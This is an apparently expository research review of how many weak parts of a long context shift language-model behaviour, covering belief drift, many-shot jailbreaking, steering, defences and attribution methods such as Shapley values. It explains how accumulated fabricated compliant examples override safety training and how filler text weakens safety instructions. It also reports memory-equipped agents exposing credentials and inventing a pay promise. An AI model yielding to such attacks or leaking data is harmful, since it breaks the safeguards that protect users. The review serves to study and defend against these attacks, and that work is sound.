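# Explaining model behaviour when the cause is spread across a long context

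## What does it mean for many weak parts of a text to cause a model's behaviour?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its context is all the text available to it when it answers, such as instructions, earlier conversation, documents and retrieved notes. Changing the context can change the answer. Sometimes one sentence accounts for the change. In other cases, the effect comes from many parts of the context that each have little effect alone, which is called a diffuse influence. Diffuse influences are hard to describe with the usual form of explanation, a localized explanation, which names a few passages or a few components inside the model as the cause of an output.

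Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a case of this kind in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked language models survey questions about politics, gave them long political texts to read, and asked again. xAI's Grok 4 changed its stated position 27.2% of the time. The researchers then took six of the texts and ten survey topics, ranked the sentences of each text by their similarity to the topic, and masked the top 10, 50, 100 or 200. On the conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted in 90.0% of cases with nothing masked, and in 86.7%, 83.3%, 90.0% and 90.0% of cases with the top 10, 50, 100 and 200 sentences masked, respectively.

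DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, shifted less, and its results were less consistent. Masking 200 sentences lowered its shift on conservative texts from 16.7% to 6.7% but raised it on progressive ones from 10.0% to 27.8%. With three texts and ten topics on each side, the drop amounts to about three answers. The ranking also finds sentences about a topic, which may not be the ones that influence the model, so the masking could have missed a decisive sentence. Grok 4, at least, did not simply pick up a few remarks on the topic and repeat their position.

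### Terms

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, current Claude models can handle up to one million tokens, including the instructions, every message, tool results and the model's own output. The model processes each new turn of a conversation together with the earlier ones, so an early remark stays in the context until the conversation nears the limit, when software can replace the older turns with a summary.

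At every layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. Attention updates the vector at one token with information from other tokens. The model computes a weight for each of those tokens and mixes in their information in proportion to the weights. A token's weight may not show how much it influenced the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites a finding by Jain and Wallace that the weights agree poorly with other measures of importance, and that one can often alter them without changing the output much. The same paper reports that a method trained to combine the weights can do better, at least at predicting the effect of removing text.

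In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or habit from examples in its context, without any change to its weights. Each example is called a "shot".

Ablation means removing or masking something to see what changes. Context attribution scores each part of the context for its effect on an output, often by ablation. As *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, the ContextCite method includes or omits sentences at random, records how probable the original response remains each time, fits a weighted sum to the results, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. Testing every combination is infeasible, since a hundred sentences allow 2<sup>100</sup> versions of the context. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists other methods, including gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) and faster ways to estimate the effect of deleting each passage.

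A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to classify whether an answer came from the context or from what the model had learned in training. When the researchers paired facts the model had already learned with unrelated passages, the probes still attributed 92% of the answers to training, so they do more than detect the presence of a context. If a probe scores every token, a pooling rule such as the mean or the maximum combines the scores into one for the whole text. A monitor is any system that checks a model's inputs, activations or outputs during use and raises an alarm. It can be a probe or a second language model that reads the conversation.

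### Four patterns of influence

Suppose nine committee members all vote for a $9,000 grant. How much each vote matters depends on the rule for counting votes.

| Pattern | Rule | One yes vote goes missing | Only one member votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive part | Only the chair's vote counts | The grant fails if the vote was the chair's | The grant passes if the vote is the chair's |
| Parts that add up | Each yes vote releases $1,000 | The grant falls to $8,000 | The grant is $1,000 |
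| Redundant parts | Any five yes votes pass the grant | Nothing changes | The grant fails |
| Parts that matter only in combination | All nine must agree | The grant fails | The grant fails |

Whether any one vote is needed depends on both the rule and the other votes. If a motion needs five votes to pass, losing one yes vote makes no difference when nine members vote yes, but defeats the motion when exactly five do.

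Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, makes this dependence exact. His method sets inputs to chosen values and measures the largest change this can produce in the expected output. For example, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If each input is 1 with probability *p*, setting one input to 1 instead of 0 raises the expected output from *p* to 1, a change of 1 − *p*. Setting both raises it from 0 to 1. Jansma counts the change that either input can produce alone, 1 − *p*, as redundant, and the remaining *p* as synergistic, meaning that only changing both inputs together can produce it. The gate is 90% redundant at *p* = 0.1 but 90% synergistic at *p* = 0.9, because the other input is then usually 1 and the output stays at 1 unless both are set to 0. When two inputs simply add, the same calculation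 counts half of their effect as redundant and half as synergistic, which is a reason to treat addition as a separate pattern.

Whether the effects of parts add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. Suppose an answer starts at log-odds of −3, a probability of about 5%, and ten passages each add 1. Together they raise the probability to 99.9%, but removing any one of them only lowers it to 99.8%. Parts that add in log-odds can therefore look redundant in probability, which is a problem for any method that scores passages by deleting them one at a time.

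Real models show these patterns, though seldom in pure form. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models judge code, comments and meals after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history moved the verdicts by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty, and five one-sided turns had the same effect wherever they appeared in a fifty-turn conversation. Both results are what we would expect if the turns were redundant. But when Temkit measured the probabilities directly in two models, those of Llama 3.2 3B kept changing as the history grew from five turns to fifty. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because Temkit reports an overall pull towards "no", but every kind of history tested in the direct measurements made "yes" more likely.

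The texts Grok 4 read also show some redundancy. When Geng and colleagues gave it only the 50 sentences in the conservative texts most related to each topic, those sentences shifted 90.0% of its answers, as many as the full texts did. The texts without those sentences still shifted 83.3%, so either portion was nearly enough on its own. The researchers attribute the shift to the framing of the reading as a whole, and on the other texts the selected sentences did not reliably reproduce it.

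Some parts of a text can affect a model's behaviour only in combination. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Gemini model gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions when given only samples of reckless financial advice, or only a cue to continue in the style of harmless text. When given both, it produced harmful answers 54.3% of the time. In a related comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such susceptibility.

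*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted three of the patterns in a classifier's training data using invented words. One word determined a label alone, two were interchangeable, and two determined a label only as a pair. The classifier learned all three patterns, but each word of the last pair also moved the log-odds on its own, by a median of 2.4, compared with about 17 for the joint term. The learned pattern was less clear-cut than the one in the data, so a method that sorts causes into types can make mistakes even when the experimenter built the cause.

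### Three settings

A context full of examples is the easiest setting to control, because the experimenter knows how many there are and can shuffle, swap or remove them. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that on many datasets with many labels, performance kept rising up to thousands of examples. Random shuffling affected performance less in long contexts than in short ones, although grouping examples by label reduced it. Gains that continue over thousands of examples are hard to attribute to any handful of them. In some experiments, the effect grows as a power law in the number of examples.

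The effect of gradual persuasion is harder to divide among parts of the text because the parts differ in content and build on one another. Deleting the fourth round of a discussion, for example, removes what the fifth round replies to. Geng and colleagues had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after open debate and in 72.7% when the other model argued by supplying information. Stated positions changed in the early rounds, while the actions the model chose kept changing as the conversation went on. Long reading, as in the opening case, belongs in the same category as gradual persuasion, though nobody is arguing with the model.

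Agent memory adds a storage step. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that condense each experience into a short unit and store it, then later retrieve the relevant units and add them to the input. The model's weights don't change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on routine work and tested them at intervals with the same requests, with and without memory. Unsafe replies that came from memory generally became more frequent as the agents stored more. In one example, a summarizer merged two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, into a range for European staff. The agent then promised a third employee £20,000, a figure that was in neither email.

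A single wrongly retrieved record can cause a leak, so a growing memory does not by itself mean diffuse influence. A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues comes closer to diffuse influence. They kept one risky workflow note fixed and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer activity. Agents exposed credentials more often as this filler grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested.

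### How often a model needs distant text

None of this means that influence is usually diffuse in a long prompt. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. The researchers tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters on the first 1,000 tokens of news, Wikipedia and Reddit stories, and on government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They kept only the positions where the model, given the full preceding text, predicted the actual next token with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the runner-up. They then gave the model only the last 32 tokens before each position and added earlier text step by step until the prediction met the same standard. The length of text at that point is the minimal context length.

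For 75% to 80% of the sequences, the last 96 tokens (a short paragraph) were enough. This held across eight languages and in mathematical, medical and programming texts.

A stricter measure requires the short context to reproduce the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens, to within a set distance, whereas the first measure requires only that the correct token rank first. For LLaMA-3 on government reports, the share of sequences for which 96 tokens were enough fell from 75.2% to 36.4% under the stricter measure. With 64 tokens, it fell from 80.5% to 45.4% on news and from 78.2% to 31.7% on Wikipedia. Distant text often seems to change the probabilities without changing the most likely token, as a weak influence would. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) instead measures the shortest context that recovers 90% of full-context performance, and finds that tokens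 that need more context are learned later in training.

These figures are a limited guide to behaviour. They come from small models on ordinary prose and leave out every token the model got wrong. They also count all tokens equally, although behaviour can depend on a single token. Most words in a long reply follow from grammar and the preceding phrase, but the token that commits the model to "support" or "oppose" may be among the minority that need more context. And even when a short context is enough, that does not prove the distant text had no effect. If a report names its subject on page one and again in the last paragraph, the last paragraph is enough, but page one might have been enough too. It is still sensible to assume that the nearby text accounts for most of a model's response to a long prompt, until a test shows otherwise.

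### Detecting a change and finding its source

Vakilian and colleagues also built such a test, which compares the model's next-token distribution given the last 32 tokens with its distribution given the full context, and flags a sequence when the two differ greatly. A reference method that uses the true next token had labelled some of the sequences as needing long context. The test flagged 80% to 90% of those and fewer than 10% of the rest. A flag shows that something before the last 32 tokens affected the prediction, but not which passages did or how many.

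Detection establishes that a context has changed a model's behaviour, while source-finding identifies which parts of the context changed it. Detection needs one good comparison, such as the model's behaviour before and after the context, with and without memory, or with a short and a full view of the text. Source-finding needs comparisons among the parts, and the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the number of parts. It also needs a clear definition of a source. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* distinguishes text that influences a statement from text that supports it, since a citation can support a claim well even if the model would have made the claim without it.

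Geng and colleagues accomplished the first task but left the second open. They suggest using methods that trace causes inside the model to find the responsible passages. When the cause is redundant, even a perfect method may have no single list of passages to return, just as the five named committee members passed the grant but any other five would have been enough.

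## How does weak evidence add up until behaviour changes?

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how a behaviour that safety training should prevent emerges as examples of it accumulate in the context. They filled the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then made another harmful request. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently made it comply. On one set of requests, the share of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

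### A power law in the number of examples

A count of harmful responses reveals little about the first few examples, since a model that would comply once in a million attempts looks the same as one that never would. Anil and colleagues therefore recorded the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful response. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0 for a certain response and grows as the response becomes less likely. Its average followed a power law:

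−log *P* = *C* *n*<sup>−*s*</sup> + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets the height of the curve, *s* sets how fast it falls, and *K* is the level it approaches as *n* grows. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, with intercept log *C* and slope −*s*. In that case, with *s* = 0.5, every fourfold increase in examples halves −log *P*.

Learning from examples of trivia, logic and common-sense questions followed the same kind of curve, so the harmful case looks like ordinary in-context learning of an unwanted behaviour. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the curves for larger models had steeper slopes, and those models needed fewer examples.

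The categories of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself.

### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during two kinds of safety training, supervised fine-tuning (further training on sample dialogues) and reinforcement learning (rewarding preferred responses). Both raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to show the behaviour without examples, but neither made the slope less steep, even when the training data included many-example prompts followed by harmless replies.

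Under the power law, if *K* is zero, the number of examples needed to bring −log *P* down to a level *L* is (*C*/*L*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>. With *s* = 0.5, training that doubles *C* quadruples the number of examples needed, but enough examples will still bring −log *P* down to *L*.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples, but got a different result from training. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 prompts, including many-example prompts that ended in an appropriate reply. This flattened the slope, which went from −0.013 to 0.001 for examples of an assistant insulting the user. After 48 such examples, two AI judges rated 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task about odd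 and even numbers from its context, so the training had not disabled in-context learning.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the flatter slope to training prompts that included fake speaker labels. Prompt length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on refusals that followed at most ten examples and tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 65 and tested with no more than 48, so their results do not show that the slope stays flat beyond the lengths seen in training. On one set of harmful questions, the slope remained negative even after fine-tuning. They projected that the model would start to comply with those questions at about 256 examples, which would need four times its context window.

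### A model of accumulating evidence

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. One explanation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose a model's answers can reflect one of two concepts: *c*, an assistant with some trait, or *c*′, an assistant without it. After a context *x*, the odds of *c* over *c*′ are

*p*(*c*|*x*) / *p*(*c*′|*x*) = [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c*′)] × [*p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*|*c*′)]

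The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, before any context. The second measures how much better *c* accounts for the context than *c*′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so independent evidence adds in log-odds. Researchers call the resulting probability the model's "belief" in *c*, though it only summarises how the model answers.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) builds a scaling law on this idea, with every example adding the same amount of evidence. The paper fits the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour out. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' findings, if the raised intercept reflects a lower prior and the unchanged slope reflects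 unchanged evidence per example.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed a version that also covers steering. Activation steering means adding a vector to a running model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Their formula has three terms.

The prior is a constant, *b*, equal to the log-odds of the trait with no examples and no steering. It is strongly negative for a trait the model rarely shows.

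The evidence depends on *N*, the number of examples. In the experiments every example displayed the trait, so each one counts against *c*′ and none counts against *c*. If all examples counted equally, the evidence would be proportional to *N*, but models learn more slowly than that. Bigelow and colleagues therefore took a discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which applies a Bayesian account to models trained on mixtures of simple tasks. The *n*th example contributes *A* *n*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is between 0 and 1 and a larger α means a steeper discount. Adding up the contributions of all *N* examples gives approximately

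[*A* / (1 − α)] × *N*<sup>1−α</sup> = γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>

where γ is shorthand for *A*/(1 − α), the overall weight of the evidence.

The steering term rests on the assumption that a trait corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a linear probe can read the log-odds of the trait from the position along that direction. Moving the activation by *m* steps then changes the log-odds by *a*·*m*, whatever the context contains. Here *m* is the steering strength, which can be negative, and *a* is the effect of one unit of it. The sum of the three terms is

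log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>

The model converts log-odds into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−log-odds</sup>), which traces an S-shaped curve. One more unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but hardly changes a probability near 0% or 100%. As evidence accumulates steadily, the probability therefore barely changes for a long time, then rises rapidly and levels off.

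The crossover *N*\* is the number of examples at which the two concepts are equally likely. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for *N* gives

*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

This applies when *a*·*m* + *b* is negative. Otherwise the trait is already at least as likely as its absence before the first example.

### An invented example

Suppose *b* = −8, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and *m* = 0. The log-odds are then √*N* − 8, and the crossover is at 8² = 64 examples.

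| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 36 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 144 | 4 | 0.98 |

The first 16 examples supply half the evidence needed to reach the crossover, but someone watching only the model's answers would notice almost no change. The first example adds a full unit of log-odds but raises the probability only from 0.0003 to 0.0009, while the 64th adds about 0.06 units and raises it by 1.6 percentage points.

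Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers the crossover from 64 examples to 36, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 100. Safety training that lowered *b* from −8 to −16 would raise it to 256. As long as evidence keeps accumulating, lowering *b* by any finite amount delays the change in behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set about one trait: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "yes" fits the trait for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree would not count as adopting the trait. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B up to 128 examples, at 33 steering strengths, and sampled 100 random sequences of examples for each combination.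 They then fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α to the average probabilities.

For Llama, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, and predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and both were 0.97 for Gemma.

These results are strong for a formula with four parameters, but the held-out data varied the steering strength, not the length of the context, so the results do not show that a curve fitted to 30 examples predicts behaviour at 300. A high correlation is also easy to get when the data run from near 0 to near 1, since most S-shaped curves with about the right midpoint would produce one.

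Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with other curves on seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. The Bayesian law did better when they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, but they ran that test only on small models trained on artificial text. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

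The belief formula also conflicts with the power law that inspired its discount. When *K* is zero, a power law divides −log *P* by the same factor each time the number of examples quadruples. In the invented example, the belief formula divides it by 24 between 25 and 100 examples, and by about 20,000 between 100 and 400. The two curves can look alike over a limited range, but at most one of them can hold at all lengths. Tests could distinguish them by using many more examples than a model needs to reach the crossover.

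Steering follows the formula only within limits. With very strong steering, the answers broke down and the probability of the trait moved towards 50%, even after many examples. Phi-4-mini, another small model, showed no clear response to steering.

The formula allows only two concepts, too few to explain some of the effects already described. Examples about discrimination fit both an assistant that complies with every request and one that complies only with requests of that kind. The formula cannot represent this difference, so it cannot explain why varied examples work where narrow ones fail. Bigelow and colleagues did test a task with three labels, where the held-out correlation was 0.96, but the formula still compared only two concepts, the normal labels and a switched set.

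Most of the models were small. The one larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also fitted well, with a correlation of 0.98, but it began to match the traits after only a few examples. An influence spread over dozens of examples in a small model may therefore be concentrated in far fewer in a large one.

The formula describes averages, which is its most important limit for explaining a particular answer. The average over 100 sequences of examples could rise smoothly even if each sequence produced a sudden switch at a different point. Averaging also hides the effect of the examples' order, which *Order Matters* (2025) reports to be nearly as important as their selection. Choosing different examples changed performance only about 14% more than reordering the same ones, and GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than the other small models in the comparison. Order may matter less in long prompts, since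 Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling had less effect as examples accumulated.

### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

A rival account likens examples in the context to extra training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give it a mathematical form. In each block of a language model, an attention layer passes its output to a small network, whose first step is to multiply that output by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention output for a question *x* alone, and *A*(*C*,*x*) the output when a context *C* precedes it. The same result follows if we leave out the context and add to *W* the matrix

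Δ*W* = *W*[*A*(*C*,*x*) − *A*(*x*)] *A*(*x*)<sup>T</sup> / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *A*(*x*) gives *W*[*A*(*C*,*x*) − *A*(*x*)], which is exactly the difference the context made. Δ*W* is the smallest matrix that does this. The model never computes Δ*W*, and its real weights stay the same, so Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit.

Adding the context one token at a time produces a series of such updates. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the series as steps of gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. They acknowledge that any series of additive updates can be written this way, so the rewriting alone is weak evidence of learning. For a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights, they show that the updates equal one real step of gradient descent on a regression problem. Their experiments also use simple linear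 functions.

The equivalence holds for every prompt, even for an untrained model. It produces a different Δ*W* for each question, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this account to harmful examples in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they recorded the activation at the last token of a fixed harmful question as they increased the number of preceding examples from 1 to 16. The activation moved gradually from a region typical of harmful questions to one typical of harmless questions. They interpret this movement as implicit fine-tuning on the harmful examples, with each example contributing a small step.

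The movement fits the belief account equally well, since Bigelow and colleagues also expect activations to shift towards a trait as examples accumulate. And as written, the formula Chen and colleagues use for the shift averages the examples' gradients, so its result would not grow as similar examples accumulate.

The paper's defence is based on the same idea that if harmful examples act like harmful training, one example of a refusal might act like a corrective step. It adds the same short refusal example after every user question, without changing the model's weights. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this reduced the success rate of many-example prompts from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama and from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples the undefended figures refer to, but the success rate with the defence stayed at or below 4.2% from 32 examples to 256.

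The model did not just repeat the refusal. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests in one test rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

### Why the position of a defence matters

The same refusal example was much less effective elsewhere in the prompt. Llama's success rate was 58.0% with the example at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples. Neither account, in its simple form, predicts this effect of position, because the belief formula counts examples regardless of where they appear and the approximation of Chen and colleagues adds up gradients, which gives the same total in any order.

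Other defences show a similar pattern. Anil and colleagues tried putting refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, though the researchers did not measure how the warnings affected the model's usefulness. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) says the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely would be to limit the length of the context window, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

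*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested the effect of distance directly, although with a single harmful request instead of many examples. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted ordinary book text between a safety instruction at the start of the context and the request. As the text grew longer, the instruction became less effective, until the model resisted less well than it did with no instruction. Steering and small trained changes to the weights, both of which act at every token, remained effective at all lengths. The versions of these changes that worked best also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused by 10 to 18 percentage points.

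In the belief formula, steering likewise adds the same amount to the log-odds at every context length. But steering does not work with every vector. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to protect Llama with vectors for the distinction between user and assistant, but these either had no effect on the harmful examples or also disrupted normal use of the context.

Chen and colleagues' most effective placement for the refusal was both later in the prompt and after the question. In Llama and Qwen, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a refusal placed after the question cannot change the activation at the question, which is where their equation places the corrective shift. The refusal must instead act on the tokens that follow it, where the model begins its reply. Placing it immediately before the question would show how much of the benefit comes from being late in the prompt and how much from coming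 after the question.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Implicit fine-tuning, as Dherin and colleagues define it, is an identity that holds whatever a model does, so no behaviour could count against it. A bolder, testable claim is that examples in the context change a model in the same way as fine-tuning on them would. One could fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and compare how it and the prompted model each change, both in the activation at the question and in the answers to unrelated questions. The claim would fail if the activations moved in different directions, or if the fine-tuned copy changed its answers on topics where the prompted model did not. Chen and colleagues plotted the activation's movement only for the prompted model.

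Prompts that mix matching and contrary examples would test the belief account. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that matched the trait, but their derivation also covers contrary ones, which reduce the accumulated evidence for it. In the invented example, adding one contrary example to 144 matching ones lowers the probability from 98.2% to 98.0%. The refusals that Anil and colleagues placed at the start of the prompt also had a small effect, but the single refusal in Chen and colleagues' study had a far larger one.

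Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a refusal produces an unusually large gradient in a safety-trained model. If so, the measured size of the gradient should predict which refusals work best. The Bayesian account could explain a large effect by treating a refusal as stronger evidence than a compliant answer, but that would not explain why the effect depends so heavily on position.

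In-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how sensitive they are to the order of examples. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in different orders and found that reordering changed the model's predictions much more when the examples were in the context than when the model was fine-tuned on them. This counts against a literal equivalence, but the fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes through the examples, and its sensitivity to order faded along the way. A single pass would be a fairer comparison, because a model reads its context only once. The result also counts against the belief formula, in which order has no effect. Repeating the comparison with hundreds of examples would show whether order still matters in contexts long enough for diffuse influence to build up.

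## Why does removing one passage at a time miss a spread-out cause?

In the invented example above, 144 examples together raise the probability of a trait from 0.0003 to 0.982, an increase of 0.98. Removing one example and running the model again lowers the log-odds from 4 to √143 − 8, or 3.958, and the probability to 0.981, a drop of only 0.00075. The formula treats all the examples alike, so removing any other one instead gives the same result. The 144 drops add up to 0.11, about a ninth of the total effect, and anyone reading the list of them would conclude that no example did much.

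Each of these differences is a leave-one-out score. Let *v*(*S*) be whatever we measure when the model receives only the parts in the set *S*, such as the probability of an answer. If *C* is the whole context, the score of part *i* is

LOO<sub>*i*</sub> = *v*(*C*) − *v*(*C* without *i*)

Removing one part at a time takes one run with the whole context and one more for each part, so it is among the causal tests that need the least compute. The resulting leave-one-out scores are also still a standard target for attribution methods. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* defines context attribution as estimating the leave-one-out score of every token.

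### Why the scores fall short

The scores in the invented example are small for two reasons. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at a probability of 0.98, so losing a little evidence barely changes the output. Each added example also contributes less than the one before. Removing any one of them leaves 143, so the loss is always the contribution of a 144th example, which is the smallest.

Measuring in log-odds removes the first problem but not the second. Each removal then lowers the log-odds by 0.042 units, and the 144 scores add up to 6.0 of the 12 units that the examples supplied. The discount α determines this share. Removing one of *N* examples changes the evidence γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup> by about (1 − α)γ*N*<sup>−α</sup>, so the *N* scores add up to about (1 − α) times the total. With α = 0.5 the scores recover half the effect, and with no discount they would recover all of it. Some researchers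 call the function that sets the scale a "link", as in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which scores the words and image fragments behind answers to questions about pictures.

Gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes in the input, run into the same trouble. To apply them here, we can give each example a strength between 0 and 1, which software can approximate by partly masking the model's attention to it. With every example at full strength, the gradient for each is

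*p*(1 − *p*) / (2√144) = 0.00074

and the sum is again about 0.11. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at the crossover but only 0.018 at 144 examples, because the probability has almost no room left to rise. This is gradient saturation. A tiny gradient can mean that an input is irrelevant, or that the model already has more than enough of the same kind of input.

Integrated Gradients, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, discuss at length, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

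IG<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> at *x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)] d*t*

A path that raises all 144 strengths together from 0 to 1 passes through the steep region around the crossover. Each example then scores 0.0068, and the scores add up to the full 0.98. But these scores depend on how the model handles partly present passages, which no user would send.

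### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, reaches the full total without half-present passages. Imagine adding the parts of the context in a random order and recording how much *v* changes when part *i* arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

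Here *n* is the number of parts, *S* runs over every set of parts that does not contain *i*, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. This is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total effect, interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and if the measured value is the sum of two others, each part's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

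In the invented case, each example is equally likely to be added at any position, so its Shapley value is the average of all 144 successive increases, which is 0.98/144, or about 0.007. This is nine times the leave-one-out score but still tiny. A list of the "top ten" examples would account for only 7% of the effect, and the choice of ten would be arbitrary because all 144 tie.

Leave-one-out scores can differ from the reference scores even when only two parts overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among language-model agents that work on a task together. For one task, the reference scores for three agents were 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. These figures would result if the first agent alone achieved 6, the second alone achieved 14, the two together still achieved 14, and the third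 added nothing. In that case, removing the first agent would not lower the group's result, because the second covers its work.

The earlier committee example, with nine yes votes and a $9,000 grant, shows how each voting rule affects the two scores.

| Pattern | Leave-one-out score | Sum of the scores | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive part | $9,000 for the chair, $0 for the rest | $9,000 | $9,000 for the chair, $0 for the rest |
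| Parts that add up | $1,000 each | $9,000 | $1,000 each |
| Redundant parts (any five votes suffice) | $0 each | $0 | $1,000 each |
| Parts that matter only in combination | $9,000 each | $81,000 | $1,000 each |

Leave-one-out scores can therefore add up to too much or too little. Shapley values always add up to the right total, but it helps to have both, because the Shapley values are identical in the last three rows and so don't distinguish those rules.

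Shapley values cost far more. Since testing every combination of parts is infeasible, researchers sample random orders instead. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove that with *M* sampled orders, the sampling error for every part stays below

*B* √(2 ln(2*n*/δ) / *M*)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where *B* is the largest value *v* can take. With 144 parts, *B* = 1 and δ = 0.05, keeping the error below 0.007, which is as large as the scores themselves, takes about 350,000 orders. Each order needs 144 runs, for a total of some 50 million.

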